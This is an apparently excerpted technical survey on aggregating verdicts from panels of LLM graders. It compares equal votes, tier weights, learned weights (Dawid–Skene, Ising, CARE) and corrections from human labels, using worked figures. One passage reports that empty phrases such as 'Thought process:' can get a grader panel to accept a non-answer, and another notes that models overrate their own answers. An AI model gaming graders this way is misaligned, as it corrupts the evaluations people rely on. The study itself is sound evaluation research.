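Weights can help considerably when the gaps in accuracy are wide. Shapley and Grofman consider five voters, two who are right 90% of the time and three who are right 60% of the time. A simple majority is right 87.7% of the time, which is worse than one of the best voters alone. With weights of 3, 3, 1, 1 and 1, the group is right 92.7% of the time, because the two strong voters decide whenever they agree and the other three break the tie when they don't.

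If the accuracies are 80%, 78% and 76%, weights of 3:2:1 exaggerate the differences but may not change any verdicts. When C is the subject, any two of A, B and D can outvote the remaining graders under both 3:2:1 and 1.2:1.1:1. The two sets of weights have the same winning coalitions (groups of graders that can decide the verdict by voting together), so they are the same rule. Small panels have few such rules to choose from. *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei, 2025) notes that five voters allow only seven.

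The exaggeration matters more if the subject comes from outside the pool, because all five models then vote. A and B together have 6 votes, enough to outvote the other three, which have 5. The table shows how often the panel would be right if the graders' errors were independent.

| Accuracy of the three tiers | Equal votes | Weights 3 : 2 : 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 93%, 84%, 70% | 97.7% | 98.1% |
| 80%, 78%, 76% | 92.9% | 91.8% |

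In this panel, tier weights raise accuracy by 0.4 points when they are right for the graders. When the graders are nearly equal (second row), the weights lower accuracy by 1.1 points, even though they put the graders in the correct order.

Abramowitz and colleagues consider it "highly unrealistic" to know each voter's accuracy exactly, but they show that rough estimates can bring a group close to the best possible accuracy. In one of their examples, five voters have accuracies of 90%, 70%, 60%, 60% and 60%. The best rule is to follow the most accurate voter, which gives the right answer 90% of the time, while a simple majority is right 82% of the time. When a chair set the weights from crude estimates that understated the differences between voters but ranked them correctly, the group was right 89.8% of the time. With weights of 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1, and a coin toss to settle ties, the group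 would be right 87.4% of the time.

Their simulations support the same conclusion. When they drew five voters' accuracies uniformly between 50% and 100%, a simple majority was right 89.7% of the time. Adding a chair, with accuracy drawn from the same range, to set the weights raised this to 93.6%. These results give some support to tiers, since a tier list is also a crude estimate. However, the chair's estimates came from the voters' actual accuracies, whereas a tier list may put graders in the wrong order.

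Other results favour equal votes. Baharad, Nitzan and Segal-Halevi (2022) found in *One person, one weight* that a simple majority comes close to the best possible accuracy for some distributions of skill in which every voter is right more than half the time. Shapley and Grofman also expected a simple majority to be nearly optimal in many large groups. The formula also depends on independent errors. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) show in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* that weights based on accuracy alone can produce a confident wrong verdict when graders share mistakes.

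### How the subject changes who decides

Under the formula, a grader's weight depends only on its own accuracy, so organisers can keep the other weights the same when a model withdraws to let the rest grade its answer. But as Shapley and Grofman point out, a grader's power to change the verdict also depends on who else is voting. In the five-model pool, the group that decides the verdict changes with the model being graded.

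| Subject | Remaining weights | Who can decide a pass-or-fail vote |
|---|---|---|
| A | B 3, C 2, D 2, E 1 | C, D and E outvote B by 5 to 3 |
| C | A 3, B 3, D 2, E 1 | Any two of A, B and D outvote the rest |
| E | A 3, B 3, C 2, D 2 | A and B outvote C and D by 6 to 4 |

When C is the subject, E's vote cannot change the verdict however the others vote, although its score still affects the weighted average. E's vote can matter when A is the subject. For instance, if C and D disagree with B, E can give them a majority by joining them or produce a 4–4 tie by siding with B.

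The top tier also has the smallest share of the votes when the panel grades the strongest models. It holds 6 of the 9 votes on C's answers but only 3 of the 8 on A's. If weak graders tend to miss subtle errors, the panel is most likely to miss them in the answers of its best models. Equal votes would not solve this, since B would then hold only one of the four votes on A's answers. A larger top tier would help, as would adding a strong grader that is not itself being tested.

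### How organisers can assign tiers

Organisers can base tiers on a leaderboard, prices or developers' release classes. A leaderboard of graders is the most relevant source, because it measures how well models grade. *RankJudge* (2026) rates models on how well they judge conversations about machine learning, biomedicine and finance. The table gives the Elo ratings of six of them, with 95% confidence intervals.

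| Grader | All subjects | Machine learning | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1959 ± 80 | 1992 ± 156 | 1933 ± 129 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1867 ± 65 | 1854 ± 109 | 1850 ± 107 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1724 ± 49 | 1665 ± 81 | 1713 ± 83 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1713 ± 54 | 1743 ± 99 | 1634 ± 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1706 ± 49 | 1755 ± 88 | 1624 ± 80 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1695 ± 47 | 1708 ± 81 | 1662 ± 76 |

A boundary between GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash would be easy to defend, since their overall ratings are 143 points apart and their intervals do not overlap. A boundary at 1710 would be arbitrary, because it would give Kimi K2.6 more votes than Claude Sonnet 4.6 for a 7-point lead, which corresponds to winning about 51% of their contests. The tiers could also change with the subject. Among these six graders, Sonnet ranks third for machine learning and last for finance, while Gemini 3 Flash's ranks are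 the reverse. Even a reliable ranking gives only the order of the graders, so organisers still have to decide how much more a higher tier's vote should count.

Price is a weak guide to grading skill, even though prices are public and easy to compare. In Verga and colleagues' comparison, tiers based on price would have given the most votes to GPT-4, which agreed least with human annotators on the Natural Questions set. Price ratios are no better as weights. *Taming Scylla* lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at three times the price of Haiku 4.5, but a 3 to 1 weight ratio would be justified only if the gap in their accuracies were as large as 77% versus 60%, or 93% versus 70%.

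Release classes such as Opus, Sonnet and Haiku rank one developer's models at a given time. They are harder to compare between developers. In the table above, Gemini 3 Flash, from a class built for speed, is level with Claude Sonnet 4.6, from a mid-range class. A class's performance can also change greatly between versions, as Claude Opus's did between 4.6 and 5 on Ebadian and colleagues' test of flawed research plans.

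If organisers keep the same tiers as models are updated, the weights gradually stop matching the models. Arize advises users to replace the models in its example with newer ones, but a weight based on trust in Gemini 2.5 Flash may not suit its successor. Revising the tiers, however, can change old results without any new grading. Promoting E to the middle tier would lower C's score from 6.67 to 6.40 and raise D's from 6.44 to 6.60, so D would overtake C. Organisers can keep results comparable by recording the exact version of each grader and fixing the tiers for each edition of a leaderboard. When they change the tiers, they can recalculate the previous edition and publish both versions.

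### Checking a ranking under other weights

Organisers who keep each grader's scores separate can test other weights with little extra work. They recalculate the ranking and see which models change places, as in this table for the answers by C and D.

| Weights of the three tiers | C's score | D's score | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 : 1 | 6.25 | 6.75 | D |
| 1.2 : 1.1 : 1 | 6.33 | 6.69 | D |
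| 2 : 1.5 : 1 | 6.54 | 6.54 | Tie |
| 3 : 2 : 1 | 6.67 | 6.44 | C |
| 9 : 3 : 1 | 6.86 | 6.23 | C |

C leads only if a top-tier vote counts for more than twice as much as a bottom-tier vote. Publishing this threshold lets readers decide whether the tiers differ by that much. A fuller check would also move each borderline grader up or down a tier, leave out one grader at a time, and rank the models by each grader's scores alone, which is the most extreme weighting possible. If the same graders scored two models and all of them put one ahead, no set of positive weights can reverse the order. Recusal changes which graders score the models in the pool, so differences in graders' severity can still affect those models' order.

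Existing checks suggest that weighting graders often has little effect on the overall ranking. In *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, a second grader re-marked all 1,050 written plans. It disagreed with the original grader on 16% of individual verdicts, but the two graders' rankings of sixteen models had a correlation of 0.94. The alternative graders raised all the models' scores by roughly the same amount. *FrontierFinance* (2026) used three graders to sort finance questions by difficulty, and each grader's own ranking had a correlation of 0.95 to 0.97 with the consensus. Even so, using one grader instead of three moved 12% to 17% of the questions into a different difficulty category.

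Weights learned from data had a similarly small effect in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026). Compared with equal weights, they left the models in first, second and fifth place unchanged. The models in third and fourth place swapped, but the confidence intervals for their scores overlapped almost completely. Organisers could reasonably report such a pair as tied.

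The choice of graders can matter more than the weights. In *TF1-EN-3M* (2025), a panel of open-weight models scored fables by ten models on several criteria. The ranking was the same whether the criteria had equal or unequal weights. When GPT-o4-mini graded the same fables, its ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.78 with the panel's, so about 5 of the 45 pairs of models were in the opposite order. The weights applied to criteria, not graders, so this is only indirect evidence about weighting graders by tier.

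## The case for learning the weights from the graders' record

A tier list sets a grader's weight before the grader has graded anything. Supporters of learned weights want the weight to depend on how well the grader performs. A short test can measure this, and so can the panel's own votes, since patterns of agreement among graders can show which are accurate even when nobody knows the right verdicts.

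### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

Dawid and Skene (1979) introduced the standard method in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* to estimate how often observers made mistakes in patient records when the true response was unknown. Organisers could count each grader's errors if they knew the true labels, and could work out the most likely labels if they knew the error rates. Since they know neither, the algorithm starts with a guess and alternates between the two calculations. For pass-or-fail verdicts, it works as follows.

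1. Guess the true labels, for example by taking the majority verdict on each answer.
2. Estimate each grader's error table by treating those labels as true. The table records how often the grader passes good answers and how often it passes bad ones.
3. Re-estimate the labels. If π is the estimated share of good answers, the probability that an answer is good is G ÷ (G + B), where G = π × the product of P(vote | good) over all graders, and B = (1 − π) × the product of P(vote | bad). A recused grader contributes no factor.
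4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing. An answer that is 70% likely to be good now counts as 0.7 of a good answer and 0.3 of a bad one.

Suppose three graders vote on 1,000 answers, half of them good. Grader A is right 90% of the time, and B and C are each right 70% of the time. Their errors are independent and equally common on good and bad answers. The organisers know none of this and see only that all three graders agree on 450 answers, while A alone disagrees on 130, B alone on 210, and C alone on 210. The table shows the algorithm's estimates.

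| Round | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B and C | Chance that B and C are right when A disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting guess | | | 100% |
| 1 | 87% | 79% | 68% |
| 2 | 85% | 74% | 59% |
| 7 | 87% | 71% | 49% |
| Final | 90% | 70% | 38% |

The algorithm recovers the true accuracies and eventually accepts A's verdict over the majority's. It can do this because A agrees with B and with C on 660 answers each, while B and C agree with each other on only 580. If B and C were the accurate graders, they would agree with each other more often. Dawid and Skene called their method "slow but sure", and here it takes seven rounds to overturn the majority.

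In this example, the final verdicts match those from the log-odds weights described earlier, with estimated accuracies in place of known ones. The error table can also give a grader's passes and fails different strengths, which a single weight cannot do. If a lenient grader passes 95% of good answers and 60% of bad ones, a pass multiplies the odds that an answer is good by only 1.6, while a fail multiplies the odds that it is bad by 8.

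The method also works for numerical scores. *Scoring, Reasoning, and Selecting the Best!* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2025) used it to choose the best of four small models' answers to each question. Its error tables have a row for each possible true score, and a score of 3.5 counts half as a 3 and half as a 4. An answer's final score is the average of the possible true scores, weighted by their probabilities.

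Across four test sets, the chosen answers succeeded 67.8% of the time with learned weights and 67.4% with plain averaging, compared with 62.7% for the best single model. Changing how graders saw the answers made a much larger difference than replacing plain averaging with learned weights. In a smaller test, showing them three answers at a time, in both orders, raised the success rate from 59.7% to 66.8%. All four models also scored their own answers, without recusal.

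### Weights from a model's standing as a contestant

Peer-weighting methods use a model's success as a contestant to decide how much its grades count. Li and colleagues did this with win rates in 2023. Loi, Muià and colleagues (2025), in *AutoBench*, used average scores. In each of 40 rounds, one of twelve open-weight models wrote a question, then all twelve answered it and scored every answer from 1 to 5, including their own. The next round's weights followed the formula

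weight(j) = average score of j so far ÷ sum of all models' average scores so far.

On such a narrow scale, this rule gives nearly equal votes. The final averages ran from 3.58 to 4.17, giving weights of 7.8% to 9.0%, compared with 8.3% for an equal vote. The top model, gpt-oss-20b, scored 71.5% on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and the bottom model, Llama-3.2-1B, scored 3.4%, but the top model's vote counted only about 1.2 times as much. Li and colleagues' method, by contrast, left weak contestants with almost no weight. How a method converts standing into votes can therefore matter as much as the principle behind it.

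AutoBench's ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.78 with their ranking on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, compared with 0.61 when gpt-oss-20b graded alone. On GPQA the figures were 0.63 and 0.59. These results support using a panel, but they don't show that the weights help, because Loi and colleagues did not compare weighted votes with equal ones. They describe the weighting as favouring reliable evaluators, although the weights are based on how well a model answers, not how well it grades.

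*PiCO* (2024) makes the same link between answering and grading. It adjusts the graders' weights until the models with the highest weights also tend to receive the highest scores. On Chatbot Arena data, its ranking error, measured by permutation entropy, was 0.94, compared with 1.27 for majority voting. The gain was smaller on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, where the errors were 1.17 and 1.26. Both results come from an earlier generation of models.

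Peer weighting also makes recusal more important. A model that overrates its own answers raises its score, which raises the weight of its future votes, including its votes on its own answers.

### When the majority shares a bias

The main objection to learning weights from votes is that the method is circular. A grader gets more weight by agreeing with a consensus that it helped to create. If most graders share a bias, their agreement raises their weights, and the graders without the bias look inaccurate.

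The Dawid–Skene algorithm can fail badly when graders make the same mistakes. Suppose that B and C in the earlier example are still right 70% of the time but now make exactly the same mistakes. All three graders agree on 660 answers, and A disagrees with the other two on 340. The algorithm starts by taking the majority's side, so it estimates that B and C are 100% accurate and A is 66% accurate, and the next round doesn't change these estimates. In fact, A is the best grader and is right on 270 of the 340 disputed answers. Equal votes would produce the same verdicts, but they would not give the organisers false evidence that B and C never err.

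Results suggest that the danger also arises with real data. In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of combining the verdicts of 11 to 20 small graders on six datasets. The Dawid–Skene algorithm beat plain averaging on two of them, including one on toxic comments, where its accuracy was 73.5% compared with 69.0%. But on PKU-BETTER, a set of paired answers, its accuracy was only 55.1%, barely above chance, while averaging reached 72.6%. Shared errors would explain this failure, though the comparison does not isolate the cause.

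Loi and colleagues accept that AutoBench could become an "echo chamber" in which models reinforce one another's weaknesses. Supporters of learned weights reply that organisers can judge graders by their consistency instead of their agreement with the majority, or estimate the shared errors and correct for them.

### Testing graders for consistency

A qualifying exam can assess graders before their votes count. In *Auto-PRE*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) designed a three-part exam that needs no human labels.

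- **Consistency.** The candidate compares pairs of answers in both orders. Its mark is the share of pairs on which it gives the same verdict each time.
- **Pertinence.** The candidate chooses between a plain answer to the right question and a more polished answer to a slightly different one. For example, the second answer might explain Buddhism when the question was about Christianity. The mark is the share of pairs for which it picks the relevant answer.
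- **Self-confidence.** The candidate should be more confident when comparing answers of very different quality than when comparing similar ones. It scores 1 if it is and 0 if it is not.

Candidates must reach the average mark on each of the first two parts and score 1 on the third, self-confidence. Each successful candidate's weight is the mean of its three marks. Because the third mark is always 1, the weights tend to be close. For example, a grader with marks of 0.9, 0.9 and 1 gets a weight only 12% higher than one with 0.8, 0.7 and 1. The exam works mainly by removing graders, and for one set of open-ended questions it kept only two of the seven candidates.

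On news summaries, open-ended questions and dialogue, the resulting panel agreed with human preferences 2.4 percentage points more often than a panel of all seven. It did about as well as a panel chosen with human labels, and the automatic exam cost less than $1, compared with about $115 for the labelled one. But when the graders compared pairs of answers, the panel was less than one point ahead of GPT-4 alone, so most of the benefit on that task may come from identifying one strong grader.

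The exam still relies partly on reputation. An earlier version of the work, *An Automatic and Cost-Efficient Peer-Review Framework for Language Generation Evaluation* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2024), explains that the researchers chose the easy and hard pairs using model sizes and a 2023 leaderboard, on which GPT-4 ranked first, Claude second and RWKV 21st. They classed GPT-4 against RWKV as easy and GPT-4 against Claude as hard.

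### A reliability parameter for each grader

Organisers can also estimate reliability while ranking the answers. Many do the ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer i a strength s(i) and assumes that

P(i beats j) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(s(i) − s(j)))).

Two answers of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning, and an answer whose strength is 1 higher than its opponent's has a 73% chance. A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the comparisons.

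Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, added a parameter σ(k) for each grader k and divided the difference in strength by it. If one answer is stronger by 1, a grader with σ = 0.5 prefers it with a probability of 88%, and a grader with σ = 2 with a probability of 62%. The method estimates the strengths and the σ values together, without human labels. A grader whose preferences fit no single ranking gets a high σ, and its votes have less effect on the result.

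The researchers tested eight small open-weight graders on SummEval, which contains 16 machine-written summaries of each of 100 news articles. The table gives the average correlation with human ratings.

| Method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Average of the graders' preferences | 0.452 |
| Bradley–Terry, all graders equal | 0.494 |
| Bradley–Terry with a σ for each grader | 0.505 |
| Best single grader, with Bradley–Terry | 0.504 |

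Most of the improvement came from the ranking model rather than the reliability parameters, and the whole panel barely beat Gemma-2-9B alone. The reliability parameters still have some value, because organisers without human labels would not know in advance that Gemma was the best grader. On a set of dialogue replies, these parameters raised the average correlation from 0.585 to 0.598. Separate parameters for qualities such as fluency and relevance added little. The method needs the probabilities behind each grader's verdict, which are unavailable for many commercial models.

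The σ values track a grader's consistency more closely than its accuracy. A grader is inconsistent if it prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. On SummEval, 1/σ had a correlation of 0.90 with freedom from such cycles and 0.72 with agreement with human ratings. This partly answers the circularity objection, because a consistent grader can gain influence even when it disagrees with the majority.

The reply fails when the majority is consistently wrong. A grader that always picks the longer answer never produces a cycle, so if most of the panel does this, the method will rank answers by length. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that without known answers, no method can tell a consistent biased majority from a correct minority. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, which uses a similar parameter, also assumes that graders make independent errors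 and leaves shared biases to future work.

### Allowing for shared errors

Other methods try to estimate how far graders' votes depend on one another. Balasubramanian and colleagues use the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Each grader has a parameter for its tendency to pass answers, and each pair of graders has a coupling, which is positive if they pass the same answers more often than the true labels explain. If v(i) is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the probability of a set of votes is proportional to

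exp(Σ h(i) · v(i) + Σ W(i, j) · v(i) · v(j)),

where h(i) is grader i's tendency, W(i, j) is the coupling, and the second sum runs over all pairs.

In the simpler version, the couplings are the same for good and bad answers, and the best rule is still a weighted vote whose weights and pass mark allow for the dependence between graders. In the fuller version, the couplings differ, so the best rule also depends on which pairs of graders voted together.

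Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that ignoring dependence between graders can cause errors that adding graders won't remove. In their example, graders vote almost as a bloc on good answers, and the bloc is sometimes wrong. On bad answers they lean towards the right verdict but are more divided. If half the answers are good and the bloc is wrong on 20% of them, a rule that assumes independence will misjudge about 10% of answers, even with thousands of graders. The best rule makes almost no errors, because near-unanimity shows that an answer is good, even when the bloc votes to fail it. This works only if good and bad answers produce visibly different levels of agreement.

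The researchers tested the model with six graders, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. The graders judged whether passages answered questions, whether comments were toxic and whether news summaries were accurate. The table gives the share of correct verdicts.

| Rule | Relevance | Toxicity | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 80% | 69% | 60% |
| Learned weights, errors assumed independent | 82% | 72% | 61% |
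| Ising model, same couplings | 88% | 77% | 64% |
| Ising model, different couplings | 90% | 79% | 68% |

Learned weights alone improved on equal voting by 1 to 3 points, and the fuller Ising model added another 7 or 8. These gains required no human labels, but training took 1,000 to 3,000 answers because the Ising model has 43 parameters for six graders, compared with 13 for Dawid–Skene. With twelve graders, the Ising model would have 157. Learning doesn't always help this much. In Kohli's nine-grader panel, learned weights closed little of the gap caused by shared errors.

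CARE assumes that a few hidden factors influence many graders at once. One is the quality of the answer, and the others are shared biases, such as a preference for longer answers. CARE-SVD, the version for numerical scores, measures how the graders' scores vary together, then separates links between particular pairs of graders from patterns that affect the whole panel. It treats the strongest panel-wide pattern as quality and weights the graders by how closely they follow it.

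Zhao and colleagues report that CARE reduced error by up to 26.8%, a figure that compares it with majority voting on UltraFeedback, a set of rated answers. Compared with plain averaging, the reduction was 9% there and ranged from 5% to 33% across all six scoring datasets. For pass-or-fail and pairwise verdicts, a second version, CARE-Tensor, beat averaging on all six datasets by 1 to 13 points. CARE-SVD beat averaging on only three of them and was 9 points worse on another, so organisers have to choose the right version for the task.

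CARE can also resist some attempts to fool a panel. When an empty phrase such as "Thought process:" replaced the answer, a majority of graders accepted it 67% of the time, while CARE-Tensor never did. CARE-Tensor still accepted the word "Solution" 37% of the time, compared with 56% for the majority.

The assumption that quality is the strongest shared pattern brings back the circularity problem. If the graders respond more strongly to length than to quality, CARE's estimates of quality will reflect length instead. When organisers doubt the assumption, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to identify which pattern reflects quality.

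*JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) uses human labels from the start. It trains a small network to weight each grader differently for each answer, based on the probabilities the grader assigns to the possible scores. A grader that splits its probability between 3 and 5 can therefore count for less than one that puts most of it on 4. The method then combines these probabilities into one score. It does not directly model dependence between graders, but the paper compares it with fixed weights that do, which give less influence to graders whose errors are large or highly correlated.

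The JudgeMoE experiment used six small graders on ten combinations of dataset and scoring scale. The average correlation with human scores was 0.383 for JudgeMoE, 0.304 for equal weights, and 0.341 for both the fixed weights and the best single grader in each case. JudgeMoE's advantage over equal weights was statistically significant, but its advantages over the fixed weights and the best single grader were not. The graders' errors had an average correlation of 0.78, which leaves little for any set of weights to correct. After six more combinations, JudgeMoE led the fixed weights by only 0.025 and was ahead in 9 of 16 cases.

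Learned weights can also work badly when a new grader is added. For machine translation, Liu and colleagues added COMET, a program built to score translations, to a panel of three language models. COMET alone had a correlation of 0.433 with human scores. Adding it lowered JudgeMoE's correlation from 0.247 to 0.162, while an equal-weight panel that included it reached 0.393. The researchers found from human-labelled examples that they should use COMET alone.

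## The case for checking graders against human labels

Equal votes, tier weights and learned weights all combine the graders' own verdicts. Supporters of human labels (people's verdicts on a sample of the answers) object that no way of combining verdicts can show that the result is right. *VoirDire* (2026) proves that graders' scores alone cannot separate agreement about quality from a shared bias. Supporters would therefore pay for labels first and use them to measure and correct the graders' errors, even if that left money for only one grader.

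*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that correcting a single cheap grader for bias gave better value than paying for a leading one. With 120 pairwise comparisons by a Llama model, its method found 50% of the best items in a set when it treated the verdicts as correct, 61% when it allowed for the model's bias, and 82% when it also chose the most useful comparisons to run. Most organisers don't model their graders' errors at all, according to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026). They treat the verdicts as true or rely on informal fixes, such as combining the results of several prompts.

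### What unlabelled scores can reveal

Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Judging LLMs*, worked out when graders' scores are enough to rank the subjects correctly without labels. They assumed an unlimited supply of answers, so chance played no part.

For right-or-wrong verdicts, the result is encouraging. Let g be the share of a subject's answers that are good, a the share of good answers that the grader passes, and b the share of bad answers that it passes. Then

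pass rate = a · g + b · (1 − g) = b + (a − b) · g.

If a grader passes a larger share of good answers than of bad ones, models that are right more often get higher pass rates, so the ranking is correct even when the grader is poor. For example, a grader that passes 60% of good answers and 40% of bad ones would pass 58% of the answers from a model that is right 90% of the time, and 56% from one that is right 80% of the time. Both scores are far too low, and the gap between them has shrunk from 10 points to 2.

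The main condition is that a and b are the same for every subject. Vossler and colleagues also allow for a grader scoring its own answers differently, in which case two graders and four subjects are enough. If the two graders are also subjects, neither one's grades give a fair comparison between them. But both grade the other two subjects, and those shared results can be used to convert one grader's pass rates to the other's scale.

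The ranking can fail badly when a grader's errors depend on which subject it is grading, as Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) show in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*. Suppose a grader answers 80 of 100 two-option questions correctly and uses its own answers as the key. Subjects A and B both get those 80 right, and of the other 20, A gets 10 right and B gets 5. On those 20, a subject earns a mark only when it gives the same wrong answer as the grader, so A scores 90 and B scores 95, although their true scores are 90 and 85. Using Llama 3 70B's answers as the key to MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, scrambled the order of the top ten models, even though 79% of those answers were correct. A simulated key that was only 60% correct, but wrong at random, kept the order almost intact.

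A grader that agrees closely with people can still rank subjects incorrectly. If it agrees with the true verdicts 90% of the time, it can still score a subject up to 10 points too high or too low. Without further assumptions, the order of two subjects is certain only if their scores differ by more than 20 points.

Scores with three or more levels are harder to interpret, even if the grader treats every subject alike. Here is an invented example with scores from 1 to 3.

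| | Subject X | Subject Y |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers given 1, 2 and 3 | 40%, 15%, 45% | 16%, 64%, 20% |
| True average if the grader is always right | 2.05 | 2.04 |
| True average if a fifth of answers that deserve 1 get 2 | 1.95 | 2.00 |

Both explanations fit the same scores perfectly, but X is better under the first and Y under the second. Collecting more answers would not show which explanation is right, and Vossler and colleagues prove that adding graders may not either, since each new grader has its own unknown pattern of errors. They represent a subject graded pass or fail as a point on a line, where its position gives its rank. With three levels, the subject is a point inside a triangle, and its rank can depend on where the corners are, which nobody has measured. Prior knowledge about the grader can help, for example that it rarely confuses a 1 with a 2.

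The proof uses only how often each grader gives each score. The Dawid–Skene algorithm also uses which graders agree on which answers, so it can sometimes reveal more, but it has to assume the graders' errors are independent. Organisers without labels who doubt that assumption have a reason to prefer pass-or-fail rubrics.

In practice, many rankings change little despite these problems. Vossler and colleagues tested five benchmarks, three of them with 19 models as subjects and Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini as graders. When they allowed the graders' accuracy to vary greatly between subjects, the rankings on three benchmarks hardly changed, with correlations above 0.95 with the original rankings. The correlation fell to 0.86 on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems, and to 0.77 on MMLU-Pro. They recommend adding prior knowledge or collecting human labels in such cases.

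They also propose a statistical method that widens the margins of error to account for the graders' unknown quality. On GPQA, its 95% intervals contained a model's true rank 89% of the time, compared with 56% for a standard method that accounts only for chance. The figures for Omni-MATH were 74% and 37%. The rankings improved little or not at all. On GPQA, for instance, their correlation with the true ranking was 0.916, slightly below the 0.922 from averaging the two graders' scores.

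### How many labels a grader can save

People can label a small random sample while a model grades every answer. Suppose the grader passes 90% of 10,000 answers. People check 200 of them and pass 80%, while the grader passes 88% of the same 200. The grader's pass rate is about 8 points too high, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 82%. This method, called prediction-powered inference, is right on average however biased the grader is, but its precision depends on how well the grader predicts the human labels.

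Dorner and colleagues calculated how much work the grader can save. If ρ is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the true ones, each human label is worth at most

1 ÷ (1 − ρ²)

labels used without a grader. A correlation of 0.5 makes 100 labels worth at most 133, and a correlation of 0.9 makes them worth at most 526. They prove that no other unbiased method can do better if the labelled answers are a random sample and the method doesn't model individual questions.

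The paper's main result is that when a grader makes at least as many errors as the model it grades, ρ² is at most one half. The grader can then at best halve the number of human labels needed, however many answers it grades.

1. If a subject is right on a share b of questions, its right-or-wrong results have a variance of b(1 − b). This variance determines how many labels people would need without a grader.
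2. The grader helps only as far as its verdicts predict individual results. Replace each verdict with the probability p that an answer with that verdict is right. The average squared error of this prediction is p(1 − p).
3. Someone who guessed "right" with probability p would be wrong 2p(1 − p) of the time. The squared error is therefore half the error rate of such guesses.
4. If the grader errs at least as often as the subject, this error rate is at least 1 − b, so the squared error is at least (1 − b) ÷ 2. Dividing by the variance from step 1 shows that at least 1 ÷ (2b) of the uncertainty remains. Since b cannot exceed 1, that is at least one half.

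A better grader raises the limit on the saving. If it makes half as many errors as the subject, it could reduce the labels needed to a quarter, but no further. In tests on MMLU and MT-Bench, the saving stayed below a factor of two except when leading models of the time graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the grader's probabilities instead of plain verdicts helped, but the limit still held for the strongest subjects.

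This limit matters for panels that exclude the model being tested from grading, because when that model is the best one, every remaining grader may be weaker than it. The limit also applies to a panel's consensus, since the proof makes no assumption about where the verdicts come from. A panel can avoid the limit only if its consensus is more accurate than the tested model, which is most likely when checking an answer is easier than producing one.

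### Fourteen graders and 366 student programs

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) at the National University of Singapore compared votes and corrections on the same data. They collected 366 faulty Python programs written by high-school students. Fourteen models wrote feedback on each program, and then each model marked all the feedback, including its own, as valid or invalid. People labelled the feedback from six of the models and found that 86.5% to 95.4% of it was valid. Labelling five of those six sets took about 200 hours.

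Most of the graders accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues call this agreeableness bias. A grader with this bias can still have high overall accuracy, because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid and a grader that approved everything would be right about 92.5% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, at 53.5%, but it also accepted the smallest share of valid feedback, at 83.8%.

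Agreeable graders inflate the scores of weak subjects most. If graders pass 96% of valid feedback but reject only 25% of invalid feedback, a subject whose feedback is 90% valid gets a pass rate of 93.9%, and one whose feedback is 70% valid gets 89.7%, so a 20-point difference in quality shrinks to about 4 points in the scores.

The researchers tried several ways of estimating each model's share of valid feedback. The table gives the errors in percentage points.

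| Method | Human labels | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Worst single grader | None | 17.6 |
| Majority vote | None | 14.8 |
| Majority vote, after data repair | None | 4.8 |
| Veto by four graders, after data repair | To set the threshold | 2.8 |
| Statistical correction | None | 15.8 |
| Statistical correction | Five labelled sets | 1.2 |

The majority rule accepted feedback if at least eight of the fourteen graders approved it. About 9.7% of the verdicts were missing or unreadable, so some valid feedback did not get eight approvals. Software that matched misspelt labels and line numbers reduced that share to 3.5% and the error to 4.8 points.

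Under the veto, four graders could reject feedback that the other ten approved. This rule caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback, compared with 19.2% for a majority vote, and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. Missing verdicts hardly affected it. But more than a quarter of the invalid feedback got past all fourteen graders, so no voting rule could have caught it.

The statistical correction estimates each subject's share of valid feedback together with each grader's two acceptance rates. Applying the pass-rate formula above to every pair of grader and subject gives 196 observed pass rates for 42 unknowns. Without labels, these equations have no unique solution, because generous graders marking weak subjects can produce the same pass rates as strict graders marking strong ones. The pass rates may therefore be enough to rank the subjects but not to determine their actual scores. One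 labelled set fixed the scale well enough for the correction to match the veto, and further sets reduced the error.

The final comparison somewhat favours the correction, because 1.2 points is the correction's average error, while 2.8 points is the veto's largest error across six models. Each test of the correction used five labelled sets, which left only one labelled model to test it on. The six models were also similar, so guessing that each one matched the average of the other five would have given an average error of 2.3 points without any graders. The correction therefore roughly halved the error of a simple guess, on one task and with graders that are now more than a year old.

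It also assumes that a grader's acceptance rates are the same for every subject, which lets organisers reuse old labels when a new model appears. Supporters of labels disagree about this assumption. Dorner and colleagues estimate the grader's bias separately for each subject because it can vary widely. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that comparing two models is riskier than scoring one, because a correction that suits one model may not suit the other.

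A poor grader also needs more labels. Once organisers know a and b, they can reverse the formula:

g = (pass rate − b) ÷ (a − b).

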